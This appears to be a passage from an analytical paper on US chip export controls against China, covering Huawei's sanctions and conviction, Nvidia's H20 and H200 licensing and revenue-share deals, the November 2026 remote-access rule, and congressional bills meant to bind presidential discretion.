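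In May 2024 Intel and Qualcomm disclosed that BIS had revoked licences they held for exports to Huawei. A few weeks earlier, Huawei had launched a laptop with a new Intel processor, which angered Republicans in Congress. BIS said in July that it had revoked eight Huawei licences since the start of the year, but Export Compliance Daily (2024) noted that BIS did not name the companies. Licences from late 2020 were due to expire in late 2024 anyway, so the revocations may have cost some suppliers only a few months of sales. But suppliers could no longer assume that a licence would last its full term.

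### Huawei's recovery

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023, while the US commerce secretary was visiting Beijing. The phone had 5G speeds and a processor designed by HiSilicon. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made the processor, although BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020.

The company then expanded in AI chips, sold under the name Ascend, but did not rely entirely on Chinese manufacturers. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside an Ascend processor, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. By September 2026 Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many AI chips, to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei plans two more Ascend chips for 2027.

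Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, although large clusters and its own memory chips help narrow the gap, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Xu said the same month that Huawei couldn't make enough of the AI chips to meet demand in mainland China, according to Ganglani's *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (2026). The controls deprived Huawei of several years of growth but didn't ruin it, and its 2025 revenue was still about 1 percent below its 2020 level.

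### The verdict of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. It acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiracy to obstruct justice. Huawei will appeal. The judge will sentence Huawei in September 2027, and the penalties could run to billions of dollars, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026).

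The conviction does not change Huawei's export status. The company remains on the Entity List and subject to the foreign direct product rule. Its unlisted subsidiaries have a reprieve because BIS has extended the suspension of the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026).

Beijing won relief for Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief and the founder's daughter, but the company got nothing comparable. Canada had arrested her at Washington's request in December 2018. In September 2021 American prosecutors agreed to drop her case, she flew home, and China freed two Canadians.

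### The wrong precedent

The early leniency toward Huawei was a poor predictor of later policy. The January 2020 trade deal between Washington and Beijing left Huawei out, and four months later BIS issued the first of its two new rules. In July 2019, a Huawei manager could easily have expected a settlement like ZTE's, because the allegations were similar and the same president was discussing the company with Xi during the same trade negotiations.

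Huawei doesn't seem to have counted on a settlement, since it was stockpiling throughout. That was the right decision, and the exemptions and slow tightening gave Huawei time to build up its stocks. Its experience should lower the share of bans that other firms expect BIS to lift, which is r in the earlier calculation. By how much depends on why Washington treated Huawei differently from ZTE.

The simplest explanation is that officials thought Huawei was more dangerous, and there is good evidence for this. ABC News' *China's Huawei Technologies faces racketeering trial in New York* (2026) recounts how Washington lobbied its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. BIS also made 5G the dividing line in its licensing policy, which makes little sense as punishment for sales to Iran but fits a worry about who would build the world's networks.

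This explanation doesn't account for the timing. McCaul's letter traces the security case against Huawei to a 2012 House Intelligence Committee report, yet BIS left the company's chip supply largely intact until 2020, so something else must have changed that year. Relations with Beijing worsened during the pandemic, and Trump had less reason to hold back once the trade deal was signed. Huawei's refusal to plead guilty may also have mattered, because it left BIS with no admitted offence to settle. A plea would not, however, have resolved the concerns about 5G.

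Security concerns probably explain most of the difference in outcome. If so, Huawei's case is weak evidence of how BIS will treat an ordinary company that breaks the rules and admits it. But a Chinese company in 2018 would have struggled to tell whether Washington saw it as an ordinary company or a security threat. The 2012 report had called both Huawei and ZTE security threats, and the 2018 ban on federal purchases covered both.

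## Nvidia's China chips, 2025 and 2026

BIS cut off sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, although its own published rules allowed them. Unlike ZTE, neither Nvidia nor its Chinese customers had an offence to settle, but according to President Trump, Nvidia still agreed to pay.

### A chip built to fit the rules

The chip controls of October 2022 required a licence to export a chip to China if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Data exchange matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover both chips, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. Computer Weekly's *Nvidia warns it could miss out on $50bn market opportunity* describes how the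 company downgraded its Hopper chips for China to comply.

The 2023 limits depend largely on a score called total processing performance, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. For a chip of the H20's size, the licence requirement started at 2,400. The H20 scores 2,368, compared with about 15,800 for the H100, which Nvidia was selling in other countries.

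The score does not include memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. A chip running a finished model spends much of its time fetching the model's data from memory, so the H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its score. It was still a poor choice for training a new model.

People who wanted tight controls saw the H20 as a loophole, while Nvidia could say that it had kept to the published limit. Nvidia had twice designed chips to fit BIS's limits, and both times BIS then restricted them. This suggests a high value for q, the chance in the earlier calculation that a company faces a ban even if it complies. BIS can fairly answer that a numerical limit only approximates what officials worry about, and that they have to correct it when a designer finds a gap, but a company that complied still loses its sales.

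### The letter of April 2025

On 9 April 2025, BIS told Nvidia by letter, without publishing a rule, that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The letter contained no demand that Nvidia or its customers could meet to end the restriction.

Seven weeks later, Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived, about a tenth of its revenue, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had committed to buy, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. The charge was smaller than the $5.5 billion Nvidia had first predicted, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia revenue soars, but Huang laments China export controls*.

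The charge was so large because a chip made for one country has few other buyers. According to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), however, a customer outside China bought about $650 million of H20s in the next quarter, and Nvidia reversed $180 million of the amount it had written off. Unlike ZTE, Nvidia could also afford the loss, since its net profit was $18.8 billion in the quarter of the ban.

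### Permission at a price

In July 2025, Nvidia announced that Washington would let it resume H20 sales. AMD, its main American rival, announced the same for its MI308 chip, which BIS had stopped at the same time as the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to that summer's deal with Beijing over rare-earth magnets. The government began reviewing licence applications in late July, and some of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licences by the end of August.

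On 11 August Trump confirmed that the two companies would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales. He had wanted 20 percent in exchange for the licences, according to *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. He credited Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, with talking him down. Nvidia said only that it followed the government's rules.

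Trump also called the H20 obsolete. That is hard to reconcile with the April letter, which four months earlier had treated the same chip as a risk in supercomputers. Officials seem to have given the security risk less weight once they could trade the H20 for something. A defender of both decisions could argue instead that Huawei's chips had improved enough to make the H20 less important, but that seems less likely in only four months. A Chinese buyer could not have told from the two decisions how powerful a chip has to be before Washington considers it dangerous.

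The 15 percent was an unusual price for relief because, unlike ZTE's fine, it would have come from an American exporter that hadn't broken any rules. Chinese buyers would have felt it only if Nvidia raised its prices. The payment also would not have reduced the supercomputer risk, so any danger the H20 posed in Chinese hands in April would have remained.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, called the arrangement "a dangerous misuse of export controls". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead presented it as a model for other deals, according to a later report in Fortune (2025).

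### Whether the government could charge

Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told the Associated Press that the deal had no precedent, probably because export taxes are unconstitutional. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state, and the Supreme Court has applied this strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge depended on the cargo's value and had little to do with how much the exporter used the harbour. A charge of 15 percent of revenue has the same problem, since it also depends on the value of the goods.

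This argument has a gap. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and an H20 can travel from there to China without entering the United States, so a court might decide that nobody had exported it from any U.S. state.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers, is probably the bigger obstacle. It forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application, wherever the goods come from. The government could reply that the companies had volunteered the money and that BIS judged their applications separately, but Trump made that much harder to believe by saying publicly that he had asked for the money in return for the licences.

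Someone would also have to sue, and Nvidia had little reason to because it was better off with 85 percent of the revenue than with none. Fortune reported that Nvidia warned in a stock-market filing that a revenue share might bring litigation. No court appears to have ruled on the deal.

The deal may never have taken effect. On 27 August, Nvidia told analysts that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences, so it owed nothing. It thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of them that quarter if politics allowed, which would have given the government $300 million to $750 million. Its actual H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million. The government's 15 percent would have been about $7.5 million, and there seems to be no public record of whether Nvidia paid it.

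### Beijing tells companies not to buy

The H20 sold badly in China largely because Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "back doors" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia said the chip had none. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, above all for government work. Reuters reported that officials had called in Tencent, ByteDance and other companies to ask why they needed Nvidia's chips when they could buy Chinese ones.

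Lutnick's remarks may have made things worse. He had said on American television in July that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and aimed to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to the Financial Times, some Chinese leaders found this insulting and pushed regulators to act. In late August, six weeks after announcing the H20's return, Nvidia told suppliers to pause work on the chip.

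Beijing's pressure has at least two plausible explanations. Beijing may have been bargaining, hoping that turning down an old chip would get it a better one, which Washington did offer that December. Or it may have decided that Chinese companies should stop relying on a supplier that had cut them off in April and might do so again. The security complaint fits both explanations, but Beijing's response to the better chip favors the second.

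### The H200 and the tariff

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to "approved customers" in China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. He said the Commerce Department was working out similar terms for AMD and Intel, according to Fortune (2025). PBS noted that the offer excluded Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell generation and the coming Rubin generation.

The H200 scores about 15,800, the same as the H100. Eight months after stopping sales of the H20, which scores 2,368, Washington agreed to allow sales of a chip that scores more than six times as high. The H200 also has faster memory than the H20, and companies can train large models on it.

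BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) sets three conditions for case-by-case review. The exporter must show that the sale won't reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening its own customers. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States. A House committee responded within a week by voting to give Congress a say over such sales, as Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported.

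Under the testing condition, chips from Taiwan enter the United States before they go to China, which lets the government collect its money through a tariff. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the chips face a 25 percent tariff when they arrive. Trump imposed the tariff in January 2026 under a law that lets the President restrict imports for national security reasons.

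The tariff has a much stronger legal basis than the 15 percent deal. Congress has given the President power over imports, the constitutional ban on export taxes doesn't apply to them, and customs officers can collect a tariff without BIS charging for a licence. The tariff is also set out in writing. Scissors had predicted that the 15 percent deal wouldn't last, and the government found another method within about five months.

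A challenger could still argue that this is an export tax under another name. Trump exempted chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips in transit to China. In the harbour case, the government called its charge a user fee, but the Supreme Court treated it as a tax. However, courts have usually given presidents more discretion over national-security tariffs, and Nvidia had as little reason to sue over 25 percent as over 15 percent.

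### What BIS approved

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Republican Brian Mast, voted to publish licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. The records show that exporters had asked to sell China 3,444,160 Nvidia and AMD chips, and that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them in 21 licences. The committee calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

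EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists some of the buyers:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |

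The figure of 75,000 recurs because US licensing terms capped each approved customer at that many H200s, according to Barchart. ByteDance and Tencent each got twice that many chips by buying from both Nvidia and AMD, with a subsidiary as the buyer on the AMD licence.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told CNBC that BIS had approved about one chip in four and that this didn't look like approving everything. The figure is right, but it doesn't mean that BIS rejected the rest. The records stop at 11 May, when some applications may still have been pending, and companies that expect a limit have reason to request more chips than they need.

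Critics focused more on the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received more than 30 percent of the chips. The four account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total, though these figures count approvals, not deliveries. Some of the buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

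Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast described as suspected "smuggling fronts". The committee said every application had rated the risk of diversion as low. Neither firm answered CNBC's questions. If Mast is right about the firms, BIS was relying on conditions it had not checked. BIS replied that several agencies take part in licensing decisions.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* gives one possible reason for weak checks. Three people told the publication that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia says the process took more than half a year and ended in strict conditions and limited volumes.

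The dates fit The Information's report somewhat better. The case-by-case policy took effect on 15 January, so any licence BIS had issued under it by 11 May took less than four months to approve. That was quicker than most companies in the CSIS survey had come to expect. Nvidia may have been counting from its first talks with officials. A quick review isn't necessarily careless, since any agency would move fast on something the President had announced on social media.

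### Chips that Beijing would not let in

Few chips reached China despite American approval. By mid-May 2026, BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). Barchart reported that Chinese companies had paused their purchases after Beijing pressed them to support domestic chips, including Huawei's. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

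Beijing eased its restrictions slightly in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. Both governments were now deciding sale by sale which companies could have the same chip. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, wrote that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place to put the chips, because the United States treats it as part of China for export purposes while Beijing can still control what crosses into the mainland. But Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

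In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter ended 25 October.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with the others. $2.4 billion spread over that many chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200, and Kessler's testimony rules out large shipments before mid-July. Of the chips BIS had approved by 11 May, at least 300,000 were AMD's, which left fewer than 580,000 for Nvidia. The 600,000 figure is therefore too high unless BIS granted more licences after that date and Nvidia or its distributors still own most of the stock in Hong Kong. The sales figure is much more reliable, because Nvidia reported it to investors.

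If customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, a 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion would bring in $600 million, far more than the H20 deal can have produced. The sales were minor for Nvidia, and Rasgon called its H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

Bargaining doesn't seem to fully explain how Beijing handled the H200. The chip was several times as powerful as the H20, which Beijing had turned down, yet Beijing let in only small quantities even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. It may have been holding out for Blackwell, but if it mainly wanted better American chips, it would probably have accepted more H200s while it waited. Letting in just enough to cover the worst shortages fits better with an effort to protect the market for Chinese chips.

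### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast included none. According to AsiaOne, she did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

No one has reported that BIS withdrew the licences, so the reason was probably either Beijing or domestic politics. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told CNBC that sales had been limited because Beijing had not authorised imports. A company with a large stock in Hong Kong has little reason to send more. That would explain a pause, but it doesn't so easily explain why Nvidia gave up a business that had just brought in $2.4 billion in three months.

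American politics had meanwhile turned against the sales. Huang, who had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200, resigned the week before the halt. Reporting connected his departure to an investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and Inquisitr, citing Al Jazeera, says the news increased pressure on the administration to crack down. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia also set up a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). Nvidia may have decided that a few billion dollars of sales weren't worth the political trouble in Washington.

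A Chinese buyer loses its supply whichever explanation is right. Tencent could have met every American condition, obtained a licence from BIS and an import permit from Beijing, and still found that Nvidia had stopped shipping. In the earlier calculation, q covered only the chance that BIS would ban a company that complied. A buyer planning its data centres also has to add the chance that its own government will block the chips or that the seller will withdraw.

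### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS filed a new chip rule the day before Nvidia announced its halt. The rule took effect on 19 November and restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from data centres abroad, which they had found they could do instead of importing chips.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters anywhere in the world to get a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Computing power is significant if the chips' total score exceeds 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, or about 330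 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between them.

The rule still applies to the chips after the first sale. If a data centre in Malaysia buys them for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the change of use needs a licence. US rules normally exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but that exemption doesn't apply here.

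The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those countries if the exporter reports the sale.

The rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure during that time which parts were still valid. BIS can stop enforcing a rule with an announcement, but exporters and their lawyers still have to deal with the text until it is repealed.

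Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes contestable claims about the legal status of data centres that had already rented chips to Chinese companies. An operator that believed it was acting lawfully in 2025 may now need a lawyer to defend what it did then. For that operator, the rule resembles the H20 letter, which also restricted business that a company had built around its understanding of the limits.

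BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's security staff, had written the rule and directed its release. Such a statement is unusual because BIS normally writes these rules and other agencies comment on them. The wording suggests that BIS had lost some control over chip policy, or that it wanted others to answer for this rule. Either way, a company trying to predict the next restriction now has to watch more than one department.

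The rule did not change the policy on direct sales. Exporters can still apply to sell the H200 to Chinese buyers, BIS still reviews each application case by case, and Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits. Washington therefore closed much of the rental market but left open direct sales, which it taxes at 25 percent. Nvidia had already stopped making those sales and, as of early December 2026, had announced no plan to resume them. The Senate Banking Committee was preparing to question Lutnick and Huang, who had both agreed to testify.

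## The view that reversals weaken later threats

Most critics of the H20 decision in July 2025 worried about what China would do with the chips. Some also feared that the next US export ban would frighten nobody, because everyone had seen Washington lift one as part of a bargain.

### Who makes the argument

Koren, Kennedy, Luck and Mazzocco of CSIS make the fullest case that reversals weaken later threats. They write that the credibility of US export controls "has eroded". Officials called some measures non-negotiable and then traded them for economic concessions, so adversaries and allies have good reason to doubt the rest. They also say that Washington has effectively paused every new control that might affect China since the truce of autumn 2025. A Chinese firm that expects no new bans has less to fear, whatever it thinks of the old ones. But the pause didn't last, since the chip rule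 of 19 November 2026 was aimed at Chinese companies. Koren and colleagues' conclusion that Washington has lost the ability to use controls for national security now looks too strong.

On 28 July 2025, twenty former officials and policy experts sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick a letter, published online by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2025). They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Stewart Baker, formerly the top lawyer at the National Security Agency. Most of the letter is about the H20, but in one section they argue that the reversal would weaken export controls generally. They warned that rivals might see it as a loss of American resolve on other issues where trade and security conflict. China and 24 other countries that needed licences for such chips might also ask for more access. The signatories wanted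 Lutnick to restore the ban, which would have been the third change of policy on the chip in four months.

The letter's forecast about China was partly right. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thinks Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 partly to get better chips (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). But Beijing then let in very few H200s, which no one would have expected from the letter.

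Members of Congress from both parties also objected, but few cited credibility. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), argued that Chinese chipmakers couldn't match Nvidia's output, so a ban would not simply give them the market. Senator Elissa Slotkin (2025), a Democrat, wrote that every chip sent to China narrowed the gap between the two militaries. Five Democratic senators came closest to the credibility argument when they called the decision "an abrupt departure" from the administration's position in April (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). Congress clearly wanted to keep the chips from China, but that is weak evidence of how many members also worried about the credibility of later threats.

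### From one reversal to the next threat

A firm that sees BIS lift a ban raises its estimate of r, the share of bans that BIS lifts. If the relief price, S, seemed low, the firm also lowers its estimate of S. Both changes reduce the loss it expects from being banned. In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, a lasting ban costs 100 and compliance costs 20. With those numbers and a relief price of 10, the firm stops complying once it expects BIS to lift more than about 62 percent of bans.

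It may find a better use for its money well before that. Suppose it expects BIS to lift three bans in ten, but could raise that to eight in ten by spending 5 on lobbyists, or on getting its own government to take up its case:

| What the firm does | Spending | Expected loss from a ban | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Complies | 20 | 3.7 | 23.7 |
| Lobbies | 5 | 14 | 19 |
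| Complies and lobbies | 25 | 1.4 | 26.4 |

Lobbying is the cheapest course, and a firm that has lobbied no longer gains enough from compliance to pay for it.

ZTE's rescue gave other Chinese companies some reason to doubt later American threats, because Beijing's request seems to have done more to speed up the settlement than anything ZTE did. The events of 2025 gave Beijing a much better reason. It restricted rare earths, then won relief by agreeing to license them again, so its concession was to ease restrictions it had just imposed. CSIS describes a second round that autumn, when China announced broad new controls on rare earths two weeks after Washington issued the affiliates rule, and the two governments then suspended their measures together. Beijing could reasonably conclude that retaliation gets American controls lifted while requiring it to give up little. However, its first rare-earth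 controls were a response to Trump's tariffs, so it would probably have found this leverage even if Washington had never reversed an export ban.

### When a security reason stops meaning no

The argument also holds that reversals make officials' stated reasons for a ban less informative. If Washington has never granted relief from a security control as part of a deal, Beijing can infer from the claim that a chip is too dangerous to export that making an offer would be pointless. After one such deal, Beijing has a reason to try. Officials would cite national security whether or not the limit was negotiable, so their statements no longer help anyone tell whether it is.

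Consensus Drift's newsletter essay *Does the Trump Administration's H20 Decision Hold Water?* warns that adversaries may come to see American "red lines" as opening bids. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies had a similar worry about allies. Washington had asked the Dutch and the Japanese, on security grounds, to match its controls, and he thought they might now expect Washington itself to sell to China for "a better trade deal" (Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks*).

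The next time Washington made a threat it intended to carry out, Beijing would test a limit that it might once have accepted. American officials would then have to refuse several offers, perhaps while facing retaliation, before Beijing believed them.

The H20 is an imperfect example of a limit that moved, though. As Consensus Drift points out, the Biden administration had also allowed H20 sales, so the April ban was the exception and the July decision restored the old policy. Washington also kept Nvidia's Blackwell chips off limits throughout 2026. An observer in Beijing might have inferred a useful rule, that the United States sells its older chips and keeps the newest, even though official statements about supercomputers did not convey it.

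### The commitment problem

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used the example of a flood plain to explain why a government can struggle to keep people from expecting a rescue. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it says it won't pay for dams. But once enough people have built houses, building the dams is better than letting the houses flood. People foresee this, so they build. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but won't be the best one to follow later.

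A punitive export ban has the same weakness. BIS would like every firm to believe that a ban will last, because that deters the most violations. But by the time BIS bans a firm for illegal exports, the goods have already reached a country such as Iran. Keeping the ban costs American suppliers sales, while the government can lift it in return for a fine and a compliance monitor, or to help secure a trade deal. An official could therefore make the threat sincerely and still decide later, on the merits, to lift the ban. The main reason to keep it is to deter the next firm, and a different administration may get that benefit.

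Time inconsistency explains the ZTE reversal better than the Nvidia one. The H20 ban was meant to keep computing power out of Chinese supercomputers, and it would have kept doing so for as long as it lasted. The administration made an ordinary trade-off, giving up this continuing benefit because it wanted magnets more. That creates a commitment problem only because Washington would also have liked Beijing to believe beforehand that it would never make such a trade.

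Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up some freedom. For example, a house buyer who wants to convince the seller that he won't go above $16,000 could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Schelling applied the same idea to the US government. A negotiator who is free to make the best deal available may end up giving in, because the other side expects a concession. But if a law fixes the American position, and Congress plainly can't change the law in time, the other side has to take that position seriously.

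On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, used a similar image when he opened a hearing with Jensen Huang. He said that if advanced chips were reaching China, the door must be locked and "The key must be thrown away" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He was talking mainly about smuggling and rented chips, but that day he also endorsed bills that would limit what the administration can sell.

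### The bills in Congress

Koren and her colleagues at CSIS want Washington to restrain itself, work with smaller groups of allies and talk to Beijing about common standards for listing companies and removing them. They don't ask for such a law. Kydland and Prescott's reasoning suggests that self-restraint isn't enough, because governments have trouble promising it. Congress has gone further, with bills much broader than the Senate's 2018 attempt to undo a single settlement.

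| Bill | What it would do | Where it stood on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern | Negotiators dropped it from the 2025 defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres | Congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the 2026 defence bill |
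| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Same |
| MATCH Act | Restrict foreign companies' sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China, after giving allies 150 days to align their own controls | Same |

The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate in 2025, but the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it and it was dropped in the final negotiations, according to Khawam. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the act.

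Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the H200 decision (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval*, 2025). His committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version in April 2026, with sponsors from both parties, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).

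Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, reported that by August the three surviving bills were in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep them. Scott's approval was the last the bills needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, though both chambers still had to pass the final text and Trump had to sign it. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had answered "Correct" to a post calling the AI OVERWATCH Act an assault on presidential authority. To veto the measures, Trump would have to veto the whole defence bill. He vetoed an annual defence bill once, in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

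### How tightly the bills would bind a president

The AI OVERWATCH Act's flat ban covers chips that Washington already refuses to sell. It would not have stopped either reversal on Nvidia's chips, because the H20 and the H200 are both weaker than Blackwell. For the H200, the administration would have had to notify Congress and wait. The H20 might have been exempt from that requirement. Khawam thinks its processing power falls below the thresholds in the January 2026 version of the bill, though its fast memory might have brought it within them.

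The 30-day review is a weak restraint. It copies the process for arms sales, under which Congress can block a sale only by passing a resolution that the president signs or by overriding his veto. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s, but none has blocked a sale. Khawam says Congress gets most of its influence earlier, when senior committee members object in private and the State Department holds a sale back. That works only if the administration cooperates, and in February 2025 it ignored one of these holds and went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel.

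The ban on Blackwell-class chips is more binding, but it may not last long. If the 18 months start when Trump signs the bill this December, the ban could end in mid-2028, while he is still in office. Beijing could wait, or start bargaining over what comes next. Congress also passes a defence bill every year, which gives it a regular chance to change the law. That falls well short of Schelling's condition that the legislature clearly can't change the law in time.

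The January version also cancelled every existing licence for the chips it covered. If that clause survives, even companies that met all of BIS's conditions for the H200 will lose their licences. Congress would then be making American threats more believable while weakening confidence in American assurances. Another clause would at least give Nvidia clearer notice by banning any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets the lower of the bill's two performance thresholds. The company could no longer count on selling a new chip designed to fall just short of the higher one.

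The Chip Security Act may do more for deterrence than either of these restraints, although it does nothing about reversals. ZTE's case suggests that a company may break the rules because it doesn't expect BIS to find out, and the bill's chip tracking would make discovery more likely. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman who helped develop the bill, said the tracking information would help BIS investigate violations and deter smuggling (Export Compliance Daily). At least one former BIS enforcement official expected tracking to produce a lot of false alarms.

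### Expensive settlements and mistaken bans

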